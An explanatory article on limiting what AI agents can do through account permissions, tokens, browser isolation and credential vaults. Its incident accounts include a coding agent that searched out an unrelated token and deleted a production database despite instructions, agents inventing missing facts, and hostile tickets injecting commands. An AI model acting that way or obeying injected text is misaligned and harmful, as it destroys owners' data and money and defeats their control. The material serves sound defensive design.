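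Agents may also fill gaps with invented information. In one of Cheong and colleagues' tasks, a job application required an email address missing from the user's document. Three of the six models guessed an address in every run, even though they could have found the real one elsewhere, and all of those applications failed. The form could reject a wrong email address, but a customer who receives an invented delivery date may not find out until the parcel doesn't arrive.

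The owner can reduce these problems by giving the agent the fact it needs without the records behind it. A note beside the ticket that reads "refunded $80 on 2 October" would prevent the second payment without showing the agent the full order history. Sometimes the agent can use information without seeing it. Anthropic says that the password manager 1Password can log Claude in to a site without the password entering Claude's context. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement in which the model handles a placeholder for, say, an email address, and ordinary software inserts the real address when the message is sent.

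Placeholders don't help when the agent has to judge the information itself, such as when deciding whether a complaint is plausible. The refund line helps in that case, but only if the owner thinks of it before the agent pays twice.

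## Restricting what the account can do

If the agent does pay twice, the restricted account's refund limit caps the loss at $500 a day. Unlike limits on what the agent can see, limits on what it can do still help after it has read something it shouldn't have trusted.

Account restrictions prevent some kinds of damage better than others. Financial losses are the easiest to cap, because a server can add up the day's refunds and refuse any that would exceed a set limit. Data is also fairly easy to protect, since an account that can't edit or delete orders can't ruin them. Reputation is much harder to protect, because a site can limit how many messages the agent sends and to whom, but a simple rule can't detect whether a message is rude or reveals something private.

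### The harm bound

An account's harm bound is the most damage it can do, given its visibility and permissions, whatever the agent attempts. Call this B. Let p be the chance that a session is bad, meaning that the agent attempts something harmful in it, for whatever reason. If other sessions cost nothing and a bad one costs at most B, then

expected loss per session ≤ p × B

This is an upper limit, and most bad sessions will cause losses far below B, because an agent that confuses two customers is unlikely to empty the shop's accounts as well. The inequality holds even if bad sessions cluster, as they would if an attacker sent the same ticket 50 times in one afternoon.

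Restricting the account limits the damage the agent can do, but doesn't make it less likely to attempt a harmful action. A model reading the same tickets is as likely as before to try to change the bank details, but the server now blocks the change. A month without losses is therefore weak evidence that the agent is trustworthy.

Suppose the shop owner estimates the cost of the worst damage each account could do, and 2 in every 1,000 sessions are bad. All the figures are invented.

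| | Owner's account | Restricted account |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | $20,000 | $500 |
| Payouts diverted to another bank account | $30,000 | $0 |
| A customer's details disclosed in a message | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Harm bound | $52,000 | $2,500 |
| Most the owner should expect to lose per 1,000 sessions | $104,000 | $5,000 |

The restricted account cuts the ceiling by a factor of about 21. To get the same improvement in her own session, the owner would need an agent that had a bad session about once in 10,000 instead of once in 500. That rate would be hard to confirm, because measuring it would take tens of thousands of sessions and attackers could change their methods in the meantime. She can check a refund limit in an afternoon by trying to exceed it.

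Messages account for about 4% of the bound on harm in the owner's account and 80% in the restricted one. Halving the restricted account's refund limit to $250 lowers the bound only from $5,000 to $4,500 per 1,000 sessions, and removing refunds altogether still leaves $4,000. Once the agent can no longer move large sums, the owner should focus on the messages it writes.

The $2,000 is also the least reliable number in the table, because it covers the disclosure of only one customer's details. An agent that can see all 60 open tickets could disclose 60 customers' details, which would cost $120,000 at the same rate. For the restricted account, $2,000 is the maximum only if each session opens a single ticket and shows only that customer's data, so that the worst case is a reply to an impostor. For the owner's account, with 40,000 records, $2,000 is far too low, so the table understates the risk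 of using her session.

Potential losses also depend on time. The refund limit resets every day, so an agent that makes the same mistake daily for a month can lose $15,000 without exceeding the limit. A monthly limit would catch this. The $30,000 is what would reach the stranger's bank account before the owner noticed, so the same permission would cost her more if she checked her payouts less often.

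### Reversible and irreversible actions

An action is reversible if somebody can restore the earlier state. The damage is then the work of restoring it plus whatever goes wrong in the meantime. If the agent closes a ticket by mistake, the owner can reopen it, and the customer only waits longer. Sending a message is irreversible once the customer has read it. Refunds fall in between, because getting the money back depends on whether the customer is honest enough to return it.

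Whether an action can be undone depends on the system as much as on the action. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the blog of Railway, a company that hosts software and databases, Abdelwahab describes how the company handled deleted storage volumes until April 2026. Customers who deleted a volume from the dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds, but the same command sent through the API, the interface Railway provides for software, deleted the volume immediately and permanently. Agents tend to use the API. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay there too.

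Delays can make other actions reversible too. The shop's site could hold the agent's replies for an hour before sending them, or pay the day's refunds in the evening after the owner has checked the list. Railway similarly collects changes to a project into a list that the user can review and edit before any of them take effect. A delay only helps if someone reviews the pending actions before it ends.

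The agent also mustn't be able to delete what people would need to repair any damage it does. Recycle bins and backups give little protection if the agent's account can empty or delete them. In its guidance on permissions for agents, Microsoft recommends separate roles for reading and writing, with extra approval for deletions, exports and changes to privileges. It also advises teams to practise disabling an agent and reversing its actions before an emergency.

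A large number of changes can also be hard to undo, even if each one is easy to undo. The owner can correct one wrong product description in a minute, but if the agent rewrites 5,000, she needs a way to restore them all at once. A daily limit on how many items the agent can change is useful even when each change is harmless on its own.

### A token for domains that could delete a database

Railway changed its API because of an incident on 24 April 2026 involving PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and customers. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the incident in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. By his account, a coding agent (Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. When it encountered a credential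 mismatch, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume. It searched for a token that would allow this, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single request to delete the volume.

The volume held the production database that PocketOS's customers were using. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed Railway's ordinary backups. The newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to pick up rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings.

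The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. When Crane demanded an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane treats this as a confession. The log of what the agent did is stronger evidence, because a model can explain an action plausibly afterward without reporting what actually led to it.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses where customers reach a service. Crane and Railway agree that it could do much more, but they disagree about why. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens have no limits by operation, environment or resource, so every token is "effectively root", meaning it gives full control. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the broadest scope available. He conceded that the process for creating a token didn't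 make the choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create one gave more access than the work required.

Railway's *Public API* describes three kinds of token. An account token can do anything the user can do across all their resources, a workspace token works in one workspace, and a project token works in one environment of one project. A project token for staging should not have been able to touch production. But the guide describes no limit on the kinds of action a token allows within its scope. Somebody who manages domains for a live service needs a token that works in production, and a project token for production might still have allowed the agent to delete the volume. Only apps that connect through OAuth, a standard way for a user to grant an outside app limited access, get a set of permissions that the user approves. If Railway's account is accurate, Crane was wrong that every token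 had full control, but he had a good case that PocketOS couldn't have created a token just for domains.

Crane published his post before Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable, and that PocketOS now has all its data back. The final damage was therefore much smaller than three months of lost bookings, but Crane still spent a weekend helping rental companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

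### The dispute over Amazon's outage

A second incident, in December 2025, is less certain. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four unnamed people. They said that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a customer-facing system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the resulting interruption lasted 13 hours. According to the report, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions, and no second person had to approve the changes.

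Amazon confirmed an interruption but rejected this explanation of it. In a public statement, the company blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The event affected only Cost Explorer, which tracks customers' AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving an AI tool, but Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false.

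The two sides disagree mainly about p, the chance of a bad session. The newspaper's sources blame a decision to let an agent work without supervision, which makes a bad session more likely. The Decoder reports that Amazon says it has seen no evidence that AI tools make more mistakes. But in both accounts the agent could do more than it should have been able to, so the harm bound was too high. This is a problem for agents even if a user's mistake caused it, because an agent with a person's role gets whatever is wrong with that role. Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. If this works as intended, it lowers the harm a single session can do by requiring a second person, whichever side is right about Kiro.

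### Authority that isn't on the list

In the PocketOS incident, the agent's task didn't require permission to delete the production database. But the agent could read files, and one of them contained a token that allowed the deletion. An account's real authority includes any further access it can gain through what it can reach, and an owner who reads only the settings page can easily miss this.

Mailboxes are the most common example of read-only access that lets an agent do more than read. Many websites let users reset a forgotten password through an emailed link. If the shop's agent can read the owner's mailbox, it can request a reset link from the payment company's site, open the link and choose a new password. The agent can take over any account that sends reset links to that mailbox and asks for no second proof of identity, even if the settings page describes its mailbox access as read-only.

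Permission to edit a document can also give an agent more power than it appears to. Suppose the shop's site imports its prices every night from a spreadsheet. An agent that can edit the spreadsheet can lower the price of a $900 watch to $9, even if its account on the shop's site has no permission to change prices. The site accepts the new price because the import program has that permission. This is the confused deputy problem again, with the agent in the place of the customer who typed BILL.

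An account that can invite other users may be able to create an account more powerful than itself, if the site lets the inviter choose the new user's role. The new account also keeps working if the owner notices the attack and shuts down the agent's account. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a smart-home agent with one tool that opens the front door and another that grants somebody access to it. Granting a stranger access is worse than opening the door for them, because they could then come back.

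Ordinary permissions can also become dangerous in combination. Ji and colleagues describe a known attack on Android phones in which one app can read the user's Gmail credentials but can't use the internet, and another can use the internet but can't read the credentials. The first passes the credentials to the second, which sends them out. Microsoft warns of the same effect in a single agent with access to email, files, support tickets and code. Each connection may look low-risk to the person who approves it, but nobody has approved all of them together.

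### Why no general test can find every leak

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no program can determine for every system, by reading its rules, whether an agent could ever get a particular permission.

They used the same kind of table that underlies access control lists and capabilities, with a row for each user or program and rights such as "read" or "own" in the cells. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys rows and columns. In one example, Sam creates a file called Data and becomes its owner. An owner may give others the right to read a file, so Sam gives Joe that right. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell where it wasn't before, and a system is safe for that right if no sequence can.

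Another example shows why checking the table isn't enough. Suppose one program can read a file, and a second program has the right to read indirectly through the first. Harrison and colleagues model this with a command that gives the second program the right to read the file and then immediately takes it away. The table is the same before and after, even though the second program could read the file in between. Similarly, if an agent uses a password reset and then signs out, the list of permissions afterward doesn't show the access it had.

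The general problem is undecidable because commands can keep creating new rows and columns, so the table can grow without limit and act as a computer's memory, with the commands as the steps of a program. A protection system can be designed so that a right leaks exactly when a given program finishes running. A method that could always detect leaks could therefore determine whether any program will finish, and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no method can do this for every program. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected two errors elsewhere in the 1976 paper, but the main result stands. They also proved that it is undecidable whether a particular agent can ever get a particular right over a particular object, which is the narrower question a shop owner would ask.

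People can still search for leaks by trying sequences of commands. *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (2017) builds on a search method of this kind. Finding a leak shows that the system is unsafe, but finding none doesn't prove it is safe, because the search may not have gone far enough.

Some systems can still be analyzed despite the theorem. Tripunitara and Li give a small example in which Alice owns a file but nobody has the right to read anything. The only command that grants the right to read requires a user who already has it, so nobody can ever gain it. Larger systems can be analyzed too. According to *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from a computer security textbook, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 for which a program can settle the question in time proportional to the system's size.

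The shop owner can make her system easier to analyse by denying the agent any permission that would let it change permissions. If it can't invite users, edit roles or create tokens, it can't add rights to its own row in the table. The remaining work is tedious but finite. She has to check what the row already contains, including any mailbox or file that might hold a credential, and which people and programs act on what the agent writes.

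Some researchers draw a more pessimistic conclusion from undecidability. *SoK* (2025), a paper on trust and authorisation in agents, argues that predicting whether an agent will take a particular sensitive action is equivalent to predicting whether an arbitrary program will finish, so risk cannot be quantified in advance. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, also find that an agent's safety is undecidable in general. Limiting the agent's context and running time makes the question decidable, but answering it still takes too much computation to be practical.

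These arguments about what an agent will do are a good reason to distrust any precise value of p, including the 2 in 1,000 used above, but the harm bound doesn't require predicting the agent's behaviour. Even if nobody can predict whether the agent will try to refund $20,000, the server will stop it from refunding more than $500. *SoK* is right that a hostile text can turn a permission that looked safe into a weakness, so the harm bound has to assume the worst use of each permission rather than the intended one.

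Franco and Gershenson also show that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together, and this does affect the bound. If the payments agent in the earlier example can send up to $5,000 a day based on the support agent's notes, the support agent's harm bound is $7,500, although its settings page still shows a refund limit of $500.

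## Where the restriction is enforced

Only limits that the agent can't get around count toward the harm bound, so something other than the model has to enforce them. The website can do this because it handles every request. The browser can control where the agent goes, and the password manager can control where it logs in. Each has access to different information about what the agent is doing. The browser can track which tabs are open but usually can't tell a change of bank details from a change of font size. The website can recognise an attempt to make that change but can't detect what the agent is reading in another tab.

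### Roles and caps on the website

Most business software lets an owner create staff accounts with fewer permissions than the owner's, and giving the agent one of these is the most direct way to restrict it. The server checks each request against the account's role, so a hijacked agent (one following an attacker's instructions) can't change the business's bank details if its role doesn't allow that, however often it tries.

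The agent can still do anything the role allows. Software companies design roles around people's jobs, so an owner who wants an agent only to read and answer open tickets may have to give it the "customer support" role, which might also let it view every customer's record and export data. If a single permission covers both viewing and refunding orders, the owner can't grant one without the other.

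Some services let a user delegate access to an account instead. In Gmail, for example, a delegate can open the user's mailbox from the delegate's own Google account. The delegate can read, send and delete mail but can't change the user's password, and the user can withdraw access without changing the password. This is better than a shared login, but it wouldn't have stopped the resignation letter in OpenAI's test, because a delegate can write to anyone.

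A daily spending cap can fail when requests arrive together. If the server checks the day's total for two $400 refunds before recording either, both can pass a $500 limit. A cap also covers only what its designers thought to count, so an agent that has reached its refund limit may still be able to issue store credit or send a free replacement.

A user who wants an agent to buy things can have the card issuer enforce a spending limit. Some issuers offer virtual cards with a set limit and decline any charge above it, whichever shop it comes from. This doesn't help if the user's ordinary card is also saved in the shop account, because the agent can choose that card at checkout.

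### One token, from request to refusal

An app that connects through OAuth can get narrower permissions than a role allows, because its token has a scope that defines what the app may do with it. For example, the shop's agent might work through the platform's API instead of its web pages and need permission to read open tickets and send replies.

At 9:00 the owner clicks "Connect" in the agent's app. The app sends her browser to the platform's login page with the app's identifier and the permissions it requests. She logs in there, so the app never receives her password, and then approves the permissions. The platform sends her browser back to the app with a single-use code. The app exchanges this code for an access token, which it must include with every request, and a refresh token for getting new access tokens. The platform records which permissions the owner approved and, in this example,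 sets the access token to expire after an hour.

A few minutes later the agent opens the ticket that tells it to redirect the shop's payouts, and it obeys.

| Time | Request | What the server finds | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:05 | Read the ticket | Valid token, reading allowed | The ticket |
| 9:06 | Change the payout account | Valid token, action outside its scope | Refused: insufficient scope |
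| 10:01 | Read another ticket | Token expired at 10:00 | Refused: invalid token |
| 10:02 | Read it again with a new token | Valid token, same scope | The ticket |
| 14:01 | Read another ticket, after the owner disconnects the app | Revoked token | Refused: invalid token |

The refusal at 9:06 doesn't depend on how persuasive the ticket was. The agent also can't widen its access by renewing the token, because OAuth doesn't let a refresh token obtain permissions that the user never approved. But the agent can still send the attacker's words to customers, since replying is within its scope.

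The refusal at 14:01 in the table is not guaranteed. Some servers look up each token in a database, so they can reject it as soon as the owner revokes it. Others avoid the lookup by issuing signed tokens that contain their own scope and expiry time. A server that checks only the signature will accept such a token until it expires, even if the owner disconnected the app half an hour earlier. Saltzer and Schroeder told designers to be suspicious of this kind of shortcut. A short token lifetime reduces the problem, but even one hour leaves time for serious damage, since an agent can delete a database in nine seconds.

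Scopes can also be crude. A typical scope covers a kind of action, such as issuing refunds, without limiting the amount or the customer. A 2023 extension to OAuth, Rich Authorization Requests, lets an app request a much more specific permission, such as making one payment of €123.50 to a named merchant. The site has to support the extension, and a daily limit would still require the server to keep a running total.

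Most sites accept OAuth tokens only through their APIs, while their web pages rely on cookies. Suppose a shop owner gives an agent a narrow token but also lets it control a browser where she is logged in. If the API blocks a change to the bank details, the agent can open the settings page and change them there. It may do this even without an attacker's help. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data had looked for a stronger credential after hitting an obstacle. The token therefore protects the shop only if the owner keeps the agent out of her logged-in session.

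### Why an ordinary session has no such limits

A typical session record only identifies the account, so the server allows whatever the account may do. A session cookie could in principle work much like a token, because in both cases the server looks up a string to decide what to allow. The cookie's own settings, including its expiry time and the sites to which the browser may send it, control when and where it is sent but don't limit what a request can do.

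A site that uses cookies can offer a read-only session by adding a field to the session record and checking it before every change. Some sites already do something similar for a few actions. GitHub, for example, asks logged-in users to prove their identity again before they add a new access key.

Consumer sites rarely offer a role with fewer permissions. Business software has such roles because a company's employees need different permissions, whereas a supermarket designs a customer account for one person spending her own money. Adding a restricted role would require new settings, and support staff would have to explain to customers why orders were refused. Few customers had much reason to ask for such a role before agents existed.

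Some sites may also prefer that people keep doing their own shopping. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes Perplexity's claim that Amazon wants to block its agent because agents "don't have eyeballs" for advertising. Amazon was suing Perplexity, so Perplexity is hardly a neutral source on Amazon's motives, but a shop that earns money from advertising does have a reason not to make agents too convenient.

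### Standards for delegating to an agent

To treat agents differently, a site would need a reliable way to know that a request came from an agent and whom the agent was working for. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published a partial solution in 2020, an OAuth standard for exchanging tokens that distinguishes impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, a program gets a token that makes it look exactly like the user, while in delegation the token identifies both the user and the program acting for her. A shop that received a delegation token could refuse to change bank details whenever the token identified an agent, and its logs would show who had tried.

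*On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents*, a 2025 proposal to the IETF, would have the app specify which agent wants access, so that the user could consent to that particular agent. The token would then identify the user, the app and the agent. But the proposal is an individual draft, which anyone can submit and which lapses after six months unless somebody renews it, so it is weak evidence that websites will adopt the idea.

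Another IETF group, Web Bot Auth, is working on signatures that automated software could attach to its requests to prove who operates it. Signatures would be much more reliable than the user-agent string, which any program can copy. They would help a site recognise an agent but wouldn't limit what the agent could do.

NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper in February 2026 on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. It invited comments on a possible project to show how organisations could apply existing standards, including OAuth, to their agents. This early work is more relevant to a company's own systems than to somebody's supermarket account. The W3C discussion in November 2025 was closer to the problem of a logged-in browser, but it was a conversation among members, not a proposed standard.

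Even with a finished standard for delegation, each website would decide which permissions to offer. A token can correctly identify the agent and still give it full access if the site offers no narrower option.

### Logged-out mode, profiles and allowlists

A user can restrict the browser without waiting for the website to add restrictions. The simplest way is to not give the agent access to her logged-in sessions. OpenAI's Atlas browser had a logged-out mode for this in December 2025.

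A hijacked agent in this mode can't read her email, but it can still fill in public forms and repeat anything she included in her request. If the browser runs on her own computer, the agent may also be able to reach devices on her home network, such as a printer whose settings page has no password. Once she logs in to a site, the protection ends for that site. If she signs in only to the sites a task needs, the agent has full access to a few accounts instead of all of them.

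A separate browser profile makes this arrangement permanent. A profile has its own cookies, saved passwords and history, so the shop owner could create one for the agent and log in there only to the agent's staff account. The browser would then have no cookie to send to her bank. However, profiles tend to accumulate other logins. If she signs in to her email once to fetch a code and forgets to sign out, the agent has access to her mailbox from then on. Turning on synchronisation may also copy her saved passwords into the profile.

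Developers who run agents often use browser contexts instead. A context is a temporary set of cookies and stored data, like a private browsing window, and one running browser can hold many of them. Web pages in one context can't read the cookies of another. But if the agent can run code that controls the whole browser through its debugging interface, it can list the contexts and read the cookies in each. The same browser process also manages all the contexts, so a serious bug in it could expose them all.

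A separate profile isolates the agent better if it runs in its own browser process, because control of one browser then doesn't include control of the other. Chrome profiles in the same data folder normally share a main process, so the owner would have to start the agent's browser with a different data folder instead of just opening a second profile window. Even then, an agent that can read files on her computer may be able to open the folder that holds her own profile. A separate operating-system account prevents this, and a separate machine is safer still.

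An allowlist restricts which sites the agent can open, not what it can do in a session. Before the agent opens a page, the browser or the agent's harness checks whether the site is on the list and refuses if it isn't. This would have stopped Brave's attack on Comet from reaching Gmail if Gmail wasn't on the list. But an approved site can still be dangerous. The shop's admin site has to be on the list, and it contains both the hostile tickets and the page for changing bank details. A list can also become unsafe without anyone editing it, as Salesforce's did when an approved domain expired.

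### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

An allowlist usually doesn't distinguish between sites the agent needs to read and sites where it needs to act. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a more precise version that Google designed for the agent in Chrome. It builds on the origin, the combination of protocol, host name and port that browsers already use to keep websites apart.

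Chrome's design keeps two sets of origins for each session. The agent can read pages from read-only origins, and on read-writable origins it can also click and type. Parker gives the example of an agent that collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another. The recipe site could be read-only and the supermarket read-writable. If someone posted a comment under the recipe instructing the agent to fetch the user's bank balance, the agent couldn't read the balance because the bank would be in neither set. The agent could still pass what it read on the recipe site to the supermarket, because data from readable origins may go to writable ones.

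The agent's planning model proposes an origin, and a component called a gating function accepts or rejects it based on its relevance to the task. The gating function is not exposed to untrusted web content, because a hostile page could otherwise manipulate it as well as the planner. When the planner proposes visiting a site outside the readable set, a variant of Chrome's User Alignment Critic (a separate model that checks proposed actions) decides whether the site is relevant. The same critic checks the new origin if a page tries to redirect the browser.

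The browser can then enforce the result by withholding content from the model. Many pages include frames from other sites, such as advertisements, and the browser doesn't pass the model any frame from an origin outside the set. Chrome also has a fixed rule that any address the model writes itself must be a known, public one, which is meant to prevent leaks like the one from Salesforce's agent.

Chrome strictly enforces the set of sites the agent may use, but the gate has to judge which sites belong in that set. If the gate wrongly admits the user's bank, this enforcement won't keep the agent out. Chrome separately asks the user to confirm before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, which it identifies from a list rather than with a model. This lets the user catch the gate's worst mistakes, as long as the site is on the list and she reads the confirmation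 request.

Parker wrote in December 2025 that Chrome had begun with a simpler form of gating that tracked only the read-writable set, and that Google would adjust the system after seeing how it affected people's tasks. At that point, the product did not yet include the design's distinction between sites the agent could only read and sites where it could act.

Even the complete design would do little to protect the shop. The tickets, the refund button and the bank details are probably all on the same origin, which has to be read-writable for the agent to reply. The resignation attack also stayed within one site. Origin sets are good at stopping attacks from spreading between sites through the agent, but within a site the agent has whatever permissions the account has.

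Chrome also tries to pause for the user's approval before a purchase, a message or another consequential action. That could catch the resignation letter, but only if Chrome recognises the action as consequential, and Parker acknowledges that Google is still working on edge cases.

### Passwords the model never sees

A password manager can log the agent in without revealing the password to the model. When the agent reaches a login page, it calls the manager, which checks the site's address, fills in the form and returns control. In Chrome, the user has to confirm before the agent signs in this way, and the model has no direct access to stored passwords.

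A password manager can log the agent in without putting the password in the model's context. The password then can't end up in a saved conversation, and a hostile page can't persuade the agent to repeat it. The manager also checks the site's address, so it won't fill in a shop's password on a site that merely looks like the shop. If the manager fills in the form but leaves the agent to submit it, the agent may be able to press "Show password" or read the value from the page's code. It is safer for the manager to submit the form before the agent regains control.

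A password manager that hides the password from the agent doesn't limit what the agent can do once logged in. After login, the site issues the same cookie as if the owner had typed the password herself, and the agent can use it to refund $20,000 or redirect her payouts. It may also be able to create a new API token in her settings, which would give it a credential that is not stored in the password manager.

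Software that works through APIs can also use a vault that adds the credential to each request. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a vault made by their company, Corvic AI. The agent specifies a connector, such as GitHub's. The vault attaches the right credential outside the agent's environment, and only to requests for the address set for that connector.

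Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments on 27 September 2026, one with a GitHub connector and one with a connector for FRED, a source of economic data. In each, code in the agent's environment tried to find the credential or get the vault to send it to the wrong place. The code searched the environment's variables and 12 common file locations, and sent requests to echo services, which return whatever they receive and would have revealed an attached credential. The researchers wrote down the expected result of each of the 16 probes beforehand, and all the results matched. GitHub accepted a request from code that had never held the credential, and the echo services received nothing.

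The FRED connector didn't work because the vault was set up to put the key in a request header, while FRED expects it in the web address and rejected the request. Kenney and colleagues scored whether a connector worked separately from whether it was secure, so this failure doesn't affect the 16 out of 16. But it makes the FRED experiment less informative, because a vault that never attached a credential to anything would also have sent none to the echo services. The GitHub experiment is better evidence because the credential demonstrably reached the right site.

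Sixteen probes of a company's own product can show that the basic mechanism works, but not how well it would withstand a determined attacker. The researchers didn't test redirects, a compromised destination or agents that use a browser, and they say the study is small and isn't a certification.

They also scored eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. The scores are their own judgements, not measurements. Five of the threats are enough to show the pattern.

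| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| User pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Agent finds a credential in its environment | 20 | 4 |
| Somebody reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Connector has too many permissions | 20 | 15 |

The vault helps most against theft of the credential and least against misuse of its permissions. As Kenney and colleagues point out, a token with write access keeps that access when it is stored in a vault. Their estimate for prompt injection may overstate the vault's benefit. The vault prevents an attacker from stealing a user's GitHub token, but an attacker who wants the agent to delete a project doesn't need to see the token.

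A vault does have one advantage over a password manager: it handles every API request, so it, or another program in the same position, could also check what each request does. Kenney and colleagues recommend checking requests against fixed rules on things such as destination, request type and amount of data, and requiring human approval for transfers and deletions. A password manager only takes part in the login, so it can't check what the agent later does on the page for bank details.

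### When the site doesn't allow agents

A website can prohibit an agent even if its owner has restricted it correctly. Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of the site, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Under those terms, an agent shouldn't be in a customer's account, however few permissions it has. An agent that identified itself and stayed logged out would comply, but it couldn't check an order.

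Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is testing how far the law supports such rules. In March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal district judge in California, issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's Comet shopping agent. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes her as saying that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On this view, a user can't give an agent access that the site has refused it.

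In August, the Ninth Circuit decided that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, which removed the basis for the injunction. The federal anti-hacking law applies to whoever accesses a computer, so Amazon's refusal to authorise Perplexity didn't help Amazon's case if Perplexity wasn't the one gaining access. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) suggests that the decision could give AI developers some protection. According to MediaPost, the court also wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

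*Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* (Konnath, 2026) reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. Amazon lost again in September. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law, and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, the evening before. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised agent violated the conditions Amazon's customers had agreed to.

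Amazon makes a reasonable, though limited, argument by comparing shopping agents to food delivery apps. It says an app that buys from a business on customers' behalf should operate openly and respect the business's decision not to take part. Customers might reply that they are only choosing which tool to use for their own shopping. Contract law weakens that reply, because a customer who uses an agent in her account may be breaking terms she agreed to, even if nobody has hacked anything.

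The dispute over Muse also shows why better password handling may not satisfy a website. Amazon says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because it keeps them in secure storage where the agent can use them without seeing them. Both statements could be true, since Meta was describing what the agent can see, while Amazon may object to another company holding its customers' passwords in any form.

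In the latest ruling in the Perplexity case, a federal judge in California dismissed only part of Amazon's amended lawsuit. The surviving claims include those about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 1 December 2026). The August decision depended on which computer communicated with Amazon's, so an assistant built differently might not get the same protection.

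A site can block agents it recognises. Amazon blocked Muse, even though Amazon says Muse didn't identify itself. A shop owner who pays for her admin software is in a better position than an Amazon customer, because the software's supplier has more reason to accommodate her. But some suppliers require every staff account to belong to a person, so she should read the terms before she creates an account for an agent.

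## Choosing the permissions a task needs

Even a perfectly enforced limit can be the wrong one for the task. Someone has to turn "answer the customers' messages" into a list of what the account may read and do. Unnecessary permissions on that list increase the harm the account can do. If the list is too short, the agent can't finish the job, and an impatient owner may respond by giving it far too much access.

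Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action outside the minimal set a request needs, but acknowledge that this set is often unknown in advance. In practice, a person writes a fixed role, software generates a policy for each task, or the agent starts with very few permissions and requests more as it works.

### Roles written in advance

A fixed role always includes every permission that any of its tasks might need. Noyan calls this persistent over-privilege in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. Developers also request more access than their software uses. *OAuthHub* (2026) gives the example of Canvas, a platform for school and university courses. Canvas requests full access to a user's Google Drive, but it only reads files, so that students can pick one to submit. *SkillScope* (2026) reports an automated check of 68,312 "skills", which are add-ons that give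 an agent new abilities. The check classified 6,590 of them, about 10%, as over-privileged.

A fixed role has the strong advantage that nothing the agent reads can change it. For a job as repetitive as answering tickets, that may justify some unnecessary access.

### Progent: a policy for each task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a policy for the current task. Each rule in the policy has the form

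E t when {conditions}, fallback f

where E is "allow" or "forbid", t is the name of a tool, and the conditions apply to the tool's arguments, such as a recipient or an amount. The fallback f determines what happens to a blocked call: Progent can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so that the agent tries something else. Forbid rules take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

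In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. A language model writes the first policy from this request alone, and it allows only a search for that email. The list turns out to ask for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model therefore proposes rules for three more tools. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows one of them, which gives this policy:

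| Tool | Allowed when |
|---|---|
| `search_emails` | The sender is alice@gmail.com and the subject is "TODOs for the week" |
| `read_emails` | The agent requests the 20 most recent |
| `get_slack_info` | Always |
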